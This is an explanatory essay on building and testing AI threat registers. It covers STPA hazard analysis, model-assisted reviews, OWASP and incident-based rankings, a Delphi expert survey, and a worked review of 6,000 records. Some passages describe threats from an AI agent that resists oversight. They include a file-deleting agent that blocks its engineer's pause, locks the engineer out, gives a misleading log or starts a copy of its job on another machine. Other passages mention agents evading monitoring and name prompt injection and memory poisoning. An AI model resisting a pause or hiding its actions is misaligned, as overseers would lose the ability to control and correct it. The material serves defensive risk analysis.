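Many teams stop looking for threats when they no longer get new ideas, which researchers call saturation. Suppose a model can come up with 80 threats to a system and names a random 20 of them in each run. Its combined list would have about 75 threats after 10 runs and nearly all 80 after 20 runs. The list would level off the same way whether the system faced 90 threats or 900. Similarly, in the Futures Wheel study, the simulated participants ran out of new ideas while naming almost no environmental harms.

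Saturation is still a good reason to switch to a different source. If ten more runs of the model add no threats, but an hour with a maintenance engineer adds six, the list wasn't complete. A team can also analyse the system methodically, compare the list with real incidents, or survey experts.

### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method developed mainly by Nancy Leveson at MIT. Its premise is that accidents in complex systems often happen while every component works as designed, because the components interact badly or nothing keeps them within safe limits. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes five steps, which can be illustrated with an AI agent that clears old files from a company's storage and an engineer who can pause it.

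First, the analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is that the company permanently loses data it needs, and the hazard is that fewer than two copies of a needed file exist.

Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and the information that comes back. The engineer sends pause commands to the agent, and the agent sends delete commands to the storage system. The storage system returns a list of files to the agent, and the agent sends a log of its actions to the engineer.

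Third, they go through each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How the command could be unsafe | Agent's delete command | Engineer's pause command |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Old files fill the storage and the nightly backup fails | The agent keeps deleting needed files |
| Given when it is unsafe | The agent deletes a file that people still use | The pause comes when storage is nearly full, so the backup fails |
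| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes an old backup before the new one is finished | The pause comes after the files have gone |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent carries on into the next folder | The engineer lifts the pause before anyone has fixed the fault |

Some of these are easy to overlook. Few people would think of a file-deleting agent as dangerous because it might not delete enough.

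Fourth, the analysts look for causes. The engineer might fail to pause the agent because the log arrives only once a day, or because it lists files by code numbers that people can't interpret. Neither cause involves a broken part. Fifth, the analysts turn the causes into testable requirements, such as "the storage system must keep every deleted file for 30 days".

STPA guarantees that the analysts have considered all eight cells of this table, but not that they have thought of everything that belongs in each cell, since a command can be unsafe in many circumstances. The table is also limited to the commands in the diagram. If the agent's login also lets it change the engineer's permissions, but nobody drew that connection, the table has no cell for "the agent locks the engineer out". The analysis also leaves out harms that aren't on the list of losses. An agent that leaks files to a competitor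 causes no listed loss, because the company still has its data.

### Using language models for STPA

The first experiments used early versions of ChatGPT. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tested ChatGPT on three versions of a water heater, asking 78 questions such as whether switching on the heater too early could overheat the water. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. As the heater became more complicated, the share of incorrect words rose from 11% to 36%. They also found that even a wrong explanation could prompt them to think of something new.

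Their setup shows how much depends on the first step. They told ChatGPT that there were "no more dangerous events" than the ones they had listed. In trials without that sentence, ChatGPT brought up other dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing. The restriction made the answers easier to score, but a team that wants a complete list should leave it out.

Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's results with published human analyses of a car's emergency brakes and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use alone, but experts who worked with it through repeated exchanges seemed able to do better than experts working without it. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the results more relevant but less comprehensive, so they are a poor choice for anyone worried about omissions.

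Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they still depend on the diagram. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip one unnoticed.

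The researchers then used STPA on the tool itself, treating the model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers. They identified hazards such as unlogged calls to the model, reports sent out with errors remaining, and system descriptions altered to steer the analysis. From these they derived eight rules for the tool. Any team that relies on a model for its threat register could benefit from doing the same, since the review process can fail too.

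Tetteh and colleagues report that two strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered all eight rules from a description of the tool. The prompt already contained the rules, which weakens this evidence. Two weaker models recovered an average of 4.7 rules with no rules in the prompt. This result is more impressive, though the scoring relied on a keyword search.

Different models produced very different analyses from the same description. GPT-4o produced 48 slots, Gemini 2.5 Flash 128 and Claude Sonnet 4 248. Each command gets four slots, so GPT-4o apparently listed 12 commands and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 62. All of these analyses were complete by the tool's own standard. The longest isn't necessarily the best, because a model can split one command into several, and no outside safety engineers have scored the results. Gemini produced exactly 128 slots in each of three runs, so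 getting the same analysis every time doesn't show that it is complete either.

A team should therefore check the diagram before filling in the table. Two people can draw the control structure separately and compare their versions, and someone can check the agent's actual permissions. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues sensibly guards against overconfidence by flagging any analysis described as "complete".

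### What developers and researchers write about

Incidents can expose gaps in a list that the people who wrote it would never have noticed. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares risks that developers mention in model cards (documents published alongside AI models), risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository, and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. The table gives the share of the total for four of the seven categories.

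| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The study concludes that both groups tend to overlook malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents.

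Judging whether a catalogue is complete by comparing each category's share of the entries seems unfair to the researchers. A catalogue needs only one good entry on deepfake scams, however many people fall for them. If someone added 50 entries on environmental harm, malicious use would make up a smaller share of the catalogue, even though nobody had forgotten about it. Comparing shares can show where people direct their attention, but not whether a threat is missing.

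The evidence of neglect is stronger for developers, although their percentages include a lot of copied text. More direct evidence is that about 85% of the 64,116 model cards with a risk section had no real information in that section, in most cases because the developers had left the template unchanged.

### The OWASP ranking and 6,639 incidents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. The list draws on an expert vote in which about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help lead the OWASP project, compared that vote with 6,639 incidents. They ranked the same risks by how often they appeared in public records, after correcting for mistakes by the models that labelled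 the records.

The two rankings hardly agreed. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. These five risks differed most:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Poisoning an agent's persistent memory | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through an agent's tool connections | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
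| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low among incidents because companies defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed and reach the public record. The attacks on memory and tools are new, so incidents have had little time to accumulate. Misinformation and weaponised use are defined broadly enough to include many deepfakes. These explanations are plausible, so a low incident count is a poor reason to remove a threat from a list.

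Labelling the incidents with other models didn't change the order, which shows only that the incident ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of model. Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because of this result, but it isn't evidence that the experts were right. The labels also need more checking, since one of the two authors reviewed the 1,200 reference incidents alone and overruled the models on 553 of them.

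Comparing two rankings of the same 20 risks can't reveal a risk missing from both. The 2,394 incidents that fitted none of the categories may be more useful for finding one. They include wrongful identification by facial recognition and biased hiring tools, which OWASP never meant to cover because they aren't weaknesses in language models. But a team that wanted a general catalogue of AI harms could search such incidents for harms that keep coming up.

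### Company filings and 1,901 incidents

A fair test of foresight needs a list written before the incidents happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found many dated lists in the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved, using the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository.

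In 44.8% of cases, the company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began. In another 5.2% it disclosed the risk only afterwards, and in the remaining 50% it did not disclose it at all. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 62% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver assistance, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power.

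The share of incidents that companies never disclosed depends heavily on how closely a disclosure has to match the incident. It is 50% when matching by MIT's 24 subdomains, 42% when matching by its seven broad domains, and 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts. Even matching by subdomain is generous, because almost half of the valid matches in a sample relied on a general sentence about the company's AI.

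The study is close to a backtest, which checks a catalogue fixed at one date against later incidents. But companies write these filings for investors and may have no reason to mention a known harm that costs them nothing, so a missing disclosure doesn't necessarily mean they failed to foresee the harm. The researchers also judged filings and incidents going back to 2016 using categories from a repository that began in 2024, so the categories partly reflect hindsight.

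The other two comparisons are less like a backtest. The study of model cards compared how much attention each category received, and the OWASP study compared a current vote by experts with past incidents that the experts may have read about.

### How to backtest a threat catalogue

A proper backtest has to settle the rules before anyone knows the results:

- Publish the catalogue with a date and don't edit that version again.
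- Choose the incident database, the end date and the rules for what counts as a match.
- Include only incidents that began after the catalogue's date, since a report can appear years after the harm started.
- Have two people match each incident to an entry independently, with "no match" as an option.
- Score an older catalogue, or a short generic one, on the same incidents for comparison.
- Read every incident that had no match.

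Comparing the list with another catalogue matters because a vague list can get a perfect score. A list with the single entry "AI could harm people" would match every incident. An entry should count as a match only if it describes roughly how the harm came about, and the results should include the number of entries.

Counting incidents can also make a catalogue look more complete than it is. Suppose 200 incidents happen in the year after publication and 150 match an entry, for a score of 75%. If the 150 matched incidents are mostly common scams and involve 12 mechanisms, while the other 50 involve 20 more, the catalogue has anticipated only 12 of 32 mechanisms, or 37.5%. The second figure is more relevant to completeness, though it depends on what people count as a separate mechanism.

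Testing a catalogue against later incidents is harder when a language model writes it. The training data of a 2026 model may include reports of the incidents of 2025, and telling the model to answer as if it were still 2024 won't remove that information. The team has to use an older model without web search, or freeze the new model's list and compare it with incidents that happen afterwards.

A backtest against a database of reported harms measures only which threats the catalogue omitted. If a listed threat hasn't occurred, it may have been imaginary, or people may have prevented it after reading about it in the catalogue, and the backtest can't distinguish the two. A good score also applies only to the kinds of harm that get reported to the database.

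### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Experts can consider threats that have never caused an incident. In a Delphi study, they answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

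The experts rated MIT's 24 subdomains of risk, though mostly just the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to democracy on a similar scale.

If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

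These figures are average opinions and may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those estimates aren't directly comparable because the tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

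The study also wasn't designed to find missing threats, because the experts rated a fixed list. They could have agreed on every rating even if the 24 categories left out a danger. The survey's design also made one listed threat, AI welfare, hard for experts to rate. The scale for harm covered people, property, the environment and institutions, but not AI systems. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

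A Delphi study could test completeness better if each expert listed threats before seeing MIT's categories or anyone else's answers. The organisers would keep unusual suggestions even if only one person made them, and later rounds would examine how each threat might work. The order matters because agreement isn't independent confirmation once experts have read one another's reasons.

The experts still disagreed after discussion, most of all about how likely the worst outcomes were. This was especially true for risks such as misalignment and power centralisation, which have no historical record to start from. Saeri and colleagues say that the Delphi method exposes these disagreements rather than resolving them.

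### Deskilling

Deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they let AI do the work, may deserve more attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI safety research largely overlooks deskilling and addiction to chatbots. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Only ten dealt with threats to cognitive and mental health, and none was about deskilling.

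They suggest five reasons:

- Companies give priority to the harms that regulations cover.
- Companies have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less.
- Deskilling is harder to see than, say, a toxic sentence.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress.
- Academic work follows the industry's priorities.

Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this list is based largely on their own perception. Their search could also have missed papers that use other words, and psychologists and education researchers publish outside technical AI conferences. So there is good evidence that these conferences neglect deskilling, but not that nobody studies it.

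Risk catalogues also partly cover deskilling. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes overreliance among its 24 risks, and its definition of lost human agency mentions people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". A team that checked its list against MIT's categories could mark both as covered without considering how deskilling might affect its own system. For instance, doctors who always read scans with AI help might gradually stop noticing when the AI is wrong, and the hospital would then lose the safeguard it was counting on.

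Incident records are unlikely to reveal a slow loss of skill, because it has no date and no single victim. The Delphi experts didn't treat it as a leading danger. They ranked overreliance 20th of the 24 risks for expected severity, but it came eighth when they named their top concerns. A hospital could get better evidence by regularly testing its doctors without the AI.

### Threats without precedent

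For a catastrophe that has never happened, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that its chance is the same every year and ten years pass without one. The highest annual chance, p, that the record leaves open at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

which gives p = 26%. For AI the chance probably changes as systems become more capable, so the past record is even less informative. The Delphi estimates are hard to test for a similar reason. If the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is right, there is still a 78.5% chance that five years will pass without such a catastrophe.

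Expert agreement can't show that a list of threats is complete. Experts may agree because they have good reasons, or because they have read the same papers. Without past cases, nobody can check how often such judgements are right.

It is still possible to examine the mechanism. Take the threat that the file-deleting agent stops its engineer from pausing it. For this to happen:

- the agent must have an aim that the pause would interrupt;
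- it must recognise that a pause is likely;
- its permissions must let it block or delay the command;
- the engineer must fail to notice in time.

The first two conditions are hard to test, but an administrator can check the permissions today, and the company can run a drill to see how quickly the engineer notices. If the agent can't block the command, the entry is wrong as written. The team should then check whether the list left out other ways to reach the same outcome, such as giving the engineer a misleading log or starting a copy of the job on another machine.

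Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions can greatly underestimate the chance of the threat, because the conditions may be related. For example, an agent capable enough to block the command may also be good at hiding that it has done so. If each of the four conditions has a 10% chance and they are independent, the threat has a 0.01% chance, but if they nearly always occur together, the chance is close to 10%, a thousand times higher. Unless someone has evidence about how the conditions are related, the register should list them separately and note which ones the team has tested.

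## Dividing the work between models and people

A safety team has to decide which parts of a review to give to a model and how much of the output to check. The strongest reason to delegate is that people can't keep up with the literature. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of research integrity, told The New Republic that the current way of doing systematic reviews is "not sustainable going forward" (*How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*).

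*Using GPT-4 for Title and Abstract Screening* describes a feasibility study in which GPT-4 screened 43,142 records about public policy. One person would have needed roughly 750 hours to do this at the pace of the lead researcher in the gaze review, about 58 records an hour. GPT-4 excluded 41,413 records, and two people who read 100 of those found no mistakes. But the 95% interval for the error rate extends to 4%, so GPT-4 could have wrongly excluded up to about 1,650 papers, nearly as many as it kept.

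People also make many mistakes when they screen studies and extract data. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial in which a person screening abstracts alone wrongly excluded an estimated 13% of relevant studies. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data from 63 studies for six medical reviews. When Claude extracted the data and a person checked it, 9.0% of the items were wrong. When people did everything, 11.0% were wrong, and the work took a median of 41 minutes longer per study. The rates of major errors were almost the same (2.5% and 2.7%).

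A team that refuses to delegate to models may also do a much smaller review. Three people with a month might read 300 papers they already know about, and could easily leave out more than a model would miss in a review of 6,000. Models can also add breadth, as the simulated participants did in the Futures Wheel study.

When a team delegates review work to a model, it may not notice what the model leaves out. The team can also lose expertise. Someone who has read hundreds of abstracts knows how economists and computer scientists each use the word "collusion", and is more likely to notice when a model confuses the two meanings. This loss is hard to measure, but the team needs that expertise to check the model, so its checks may get worse as it delegates more. People may also approve the model's output without really checking it.

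### How well people catch a model's errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on a task much like extraction. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a value supposedly extracted by AI, and asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made earlier.

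Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. The equivalent in a risk register would be an accurately quoted threat that doesn't meet the definition of a multi-agent risk.

A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. When participants had to supply the right value after rejecting one, they rejected fewer values, including fewer correct ones, so their accuracy barely changed. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it doesn't show that the suggestions caused the misses. Gartlehner and colleagues' results suggest that trained reviewers might do better than online workers.

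In *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 977 participants screened abstracts, some with an AI's recommendation, some with its disapproval, and some with no AI input. The AI's opinion strongly and consistently swayed their decisions, while the journal's prestige had little effect. A second check is worth much less if the person doing it has already seen the first answer, though following a model's advice isn't always bad, since the model may be right.

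*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident. A team can reduce both problems by hiding the model's label and confidence until the person has recorded a decision.

Only one of the ten scientists studied by Martin-Boyle and colleagues checked a model's citations without being prompted. A record that a human reviewed the work is therefore of very little use unless the team also records what that person looked at.

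### The joint statement and RAISE

In November 2025 four organisations that publish systematic reviews issued a joint position on AI: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. They allow authors to use AI if the authors can show that it won't undermine the review. Under the statement, authors should:

- take responsibility for the whole review, including the decision to use AI;
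- justify each use in the protocol, with evidence that the tool suits this particular review;
- keep people in charge of the process;
- declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as which studies to include (help with spelling or grammar generally doesn't count);
- report the tool's name, version, date of use, purpose and limitations, and any interest they have in it;
- follow the rules on copyright, privacy and confidentiality.

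Where practical, review authors should publish their prompts, outputs, data and code. Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to consider who will use the review and how much an error would matter, but don't set a maximum error rate.

The statement builds on the RAISE recommendations (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), which are more detailed and also cover toolmakers, methodologists and organisations. Thomas and Hair presented them in April 2026 in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. A team assesses the evidence for a tool and then decides whether to use it, use it with extra safeguards, or not use it. The team should also develop its prompts on one set of records and test them on another.

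Thomas and Hair distinguish validation from verification. Validation means testing whether the tool works well enough on a given review. If it does, people needn't check every answer. Verification means that people check the outputs themselves. Thomas and Hair put screening and extraction under validation, and drafting text and translating search queries under verification.

The RAISE group posted the first version of its guidance in September 2024 and a set of three papers in summer 2025, then updated the guidance twice more before April 2026. The joint statement drew on a draft from September 2025, and Flemyng and colleagues tell authors to use the latest version of both documents. The main expectations were the same in April 2026, but the suggested wording for declaring AI use now includes how people reviewed or overrode its output.

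Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* gives one reading of the current guidance for each stage of a review. In that reading, AI searches should only supplement ordinary ones, and language models shouldn't combine numerical results across studies. Nested Knowledge sells review software and describes the guide as its own interpretation, so review authors should check the original papers.

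Cochrane acknowledged in 2025 that reviewers have no agreed standard for how correct a review should be, even when people do all the work. It is now comparing AI tools with traditional methods in about 15 updates of its reviews, and the project is scheduled to run until the end of November 2026.

### Which requirements fit AI safety

The same rules on responsibility, logging and disclosure apply to AI safety. Declaring interests may matter even more here than in medicine, because the company that made the model may also have written some of the papers under review or made the systems the register covers.

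Few AI safety reviews have a protocol, but a team can publish one without a journal or a medical registry by posting a dated document before it starts searching. Even two pages would let readers see whether the team changed its criteria after seeing the results.

Evidence that a tool worked in other fields is harder to apply to AI safety research. Many of the published tests use medical studies, which tend to have structured abstracts and standard terms. Forum posts may have no abstract, and their authors can edit them later. Missing abstracts are common in academic databases too. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) had to handle 602 of its 1,484 records through a separate route because they lacked abstracts. An AI safety team should also use a separate route for forum posts, save a dated copy of each, and test the model on them separately.

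Two requirements need adapting. Medical reviewers rate studies for bias with tools designed mostly for experiments or trials, which make little sense for a speculative threat. The source, mechanism and application tests fit better. The requirement to publish every prompt and output is unwise if they contain an unpublished vulnerability or the steps of an attack, and the team shouldn't send such material to an outside company's model without permission.

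### Which tasks to delegate

A task is safe to delegate to a model if errors would be minor or easy to notice, and tasks where errors would be both serious and hard to notice need the most human work.

| Task | Would anyone notice an error? | Cost of an error | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Rarely | Low | A program does it, and a person looks at uncertain matches |
| Suggesting search terms | Not if a term is missing | High | The model adds terms to a person's search, which the team tests on known papers |
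| Screening | Not if the model rejects a relevant record | High | The model is second reviewer, or works alone with a test set and a discard sample |
| Copying out threats | Yes, if the entry includes the source passage | Medium | The model extracts, and a person checks every entry |
| Sorting into categories | Only if someone rereads the category | Medium | The model sorts, and people code a sample and read all the rare categories |
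| Proposing new threats | Yes if one is false, no if one is missing | High | People list threats first, then the model adds more |
| Merging or deleting entries | Rarely | High | The model may suggest changes, but people decide |
| Setting priorities | Perhaps only after harm occurs | High | People decide |

Extraction is a good task to give a model, but checking its entries won't reveal a threat it left out. Missed items were the most common error in both groups in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, which tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on surgical studies, also found far more incomplete answers than invented ones. Someone should read a few papers in full without seeing the model's entries.

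### Sole reviewer, second reviewer or source of additions

Letting a model screen alone saves the most time, but the saving is small in a small review. For *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, Claude Sonnet 5 excluded 339 records. The review team later read 100 of these and found two mistakes, so the 239 they didn't read probably include about five more. Reading those 239 would have taken around four hours.

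A model can also become the sole reviewer without the team intending it. For *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, Claude sorted 687 records as "a first-pass triage and not as a decision rule". Two reviewers read all 24 records Claude proposed keeping and re-screened 66 of the 663 it proposed excluding. They agreed with every exclusion they checked. But the other 597 seem to have been excluded on Claude's proposal alone, and finding no errors in a sample of 66 can't rule out about 28 missed records among them, more than the 24 Claude proposed keeping.

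A model used as a second reviewer can only add to the papers a person has kept. Flemyng and colleagues suggest this arrangement for rapid reviews, where one person often screens alone. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 recovered most of the papers that the lead researcher had missed. Mäntylä and colleagues also found that models flagged human errors that would otherwise have left out relevant studies. Screening by one person and a model takes about half the human time of screening by two people.

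Using two models and having people settle their disagreements sounds similar but is weaker, because nobody reads the records that both models reject.

Models are best used to add to a list of threats that people have already written. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and experts criticised cancer research papers. The models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while the experts named different, complementary ones. GPT-5 found only one of the four errors that the human evaluator had spotted in the papers' results, but it also found three that the evaluator had missed.

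If people see the model's list of threats first, they may spend their time editing it and never think of threats themselves. Writing their own list first takes a few hours. Adding the model's suggestions afterwards takes only as long as rejecting the bad ones.

### A worked example with 6,000 records

Suppose a company runs AI agents that buy supplies and negotiate with other companies' agents. Two researchers and the engineer who runs the agents want to build a register of multi-agent risks. They expect about 3% of the records to be relevant. The numbers below are assumptions, except for the reading speed, which comes from the gaze review.

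They begin by posting a dated protocol that names the databases, forums and search dates and sets every threshold. It defines a multi-agent risk as a harm that requires at least two AI systems to interact, so an agent that believes a false web page qualifies only if it passes the falsehood on to another agent. They choose a screening model from a different developer than the one behind their own agents, because a model from the same developer might be biased toward leaving out threats to its own oversight.

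Before searching or seeing any model output, each person spends four hours alone writing a list of threats. The engineer works from a diagram of which agents can send commands to which, and includes ways the agents could get around the company's monitoring. They date and save all three lists.

They then run the search, compare the number of matches each database reports with the number of records saved, and check that the results include 20 known papers. Some of the known papers should come from outside computer science, such as economists' work on pricing software. After removing duplicates, they have 6,000 records.

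The researchers draw 800 of these at random and label them separately. They use 200 to write and improve the prompt, and keep 600 as a test set. The test set should contain about 18 relevant records. The model may screen alone only if it misses at most one of them. A model with 80% recall would still pass about one time in ten, so the team also needs to check a sample of the records the model discards. If the model fails the test, one person screens the remaining 5,200 records and the model acts as the second reviewer.

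Suppose the model passes, then keeps 500 of the 5,200 records and rejects 4,700. The team shuffles the 500 together with 760 randomly chosen rejects, and both researchers read all 1,260 without knowing which ones the model kept. If they find 150 relevant records among the 500 and none among the 760, they can say with 95% confidence that the model found at least 90% of the relevant records in this batch.

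If the sample of rejects contains three or more relevant records, about 19 or more are probably missing from the batch, and one person reads the other 3,940. The team should set aside time for this, because even a model with 90% recall would leave two or three relevant records in the sample on average.

The team now has 174 papers, including 24 from the first 800 records. The model copies out about 400 threats, and each entry in the register stores:

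- the threat and the steps that lead to harm;
- the source passage, word for word, with its location and a dated copy of the document;
- whether the source reports, proposes or rejects the threat;
- the agents and permissions that the threat requires;
- whether it came from the human lists, the literature or the model;
- who accepted or rejected it, and why.

A program checks that each quoted passage appears in the saved document, and a researcher judges whether it supports the entry. To test the researchers, the engineer secretly alters 20 entries, including several that quote the source correctly but do not meet the definition of a multi-agent risk. If the researchers miss more than four of the altered entries, they go through the entries again. The engineer then restores the original entries.

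The team waits until this point to give the model a description of the system and the combined list, and asks what is missing. The model may add threats but not remove any. The team applies the mechanism and application tests to every candidate, wherever it came from.

The team also logs the exact model version, dates, prompts, settings and raw answers. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a review of almost the same size, is a useful example. It screened 5,923 records and reported the full identifier of the Claude version, the number of records per batch and a setting it had left unspecified. But it had no separate set of records for refining the prompt.

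| Work | Hours for the whole team |
|---|---|
| Protocol | 15 |
| Human lists | 12 |
| Search and known papers | 16 |
| Labelling 800 records twice | 28 |
| Reading 1,260 records twice | 44 |
| Checking threats from 174 papers, and reading 20 in full | 68 |
| Sorting and merging 400 entries | 27 |
| Testing 100 candidate threats | 33 |
| Writing up and getting outside comments | 30 |
| Total | 273 |

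That is about 91 hours each, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. The extraction estimate allows 20 minutes a paper. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports less than 14 minutes for health studies, including human review, but threats described in prose probably take longer to check. If the model fails its first test, or the discard sample contains too many relevant records, the total rises to between 330 and 340 hours. Without a model, it would be about 460 hours, mostly because two people would have to screen all 6,000 records.

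The team lists the limits of the published register at the top. The 90% figure applies only to the 5,200 records the model screened, and depends on the researchers having labelled them correctly. It doesn't cover papers the search missed or threats nobody has written about. The team also reports how many of the planted errors it caught, and keeps the dated version unchanged for a later backtest. When the engineer gives the agents a new permission, the team repeats the application test, because a threat it rejected in the first version may now be possible.
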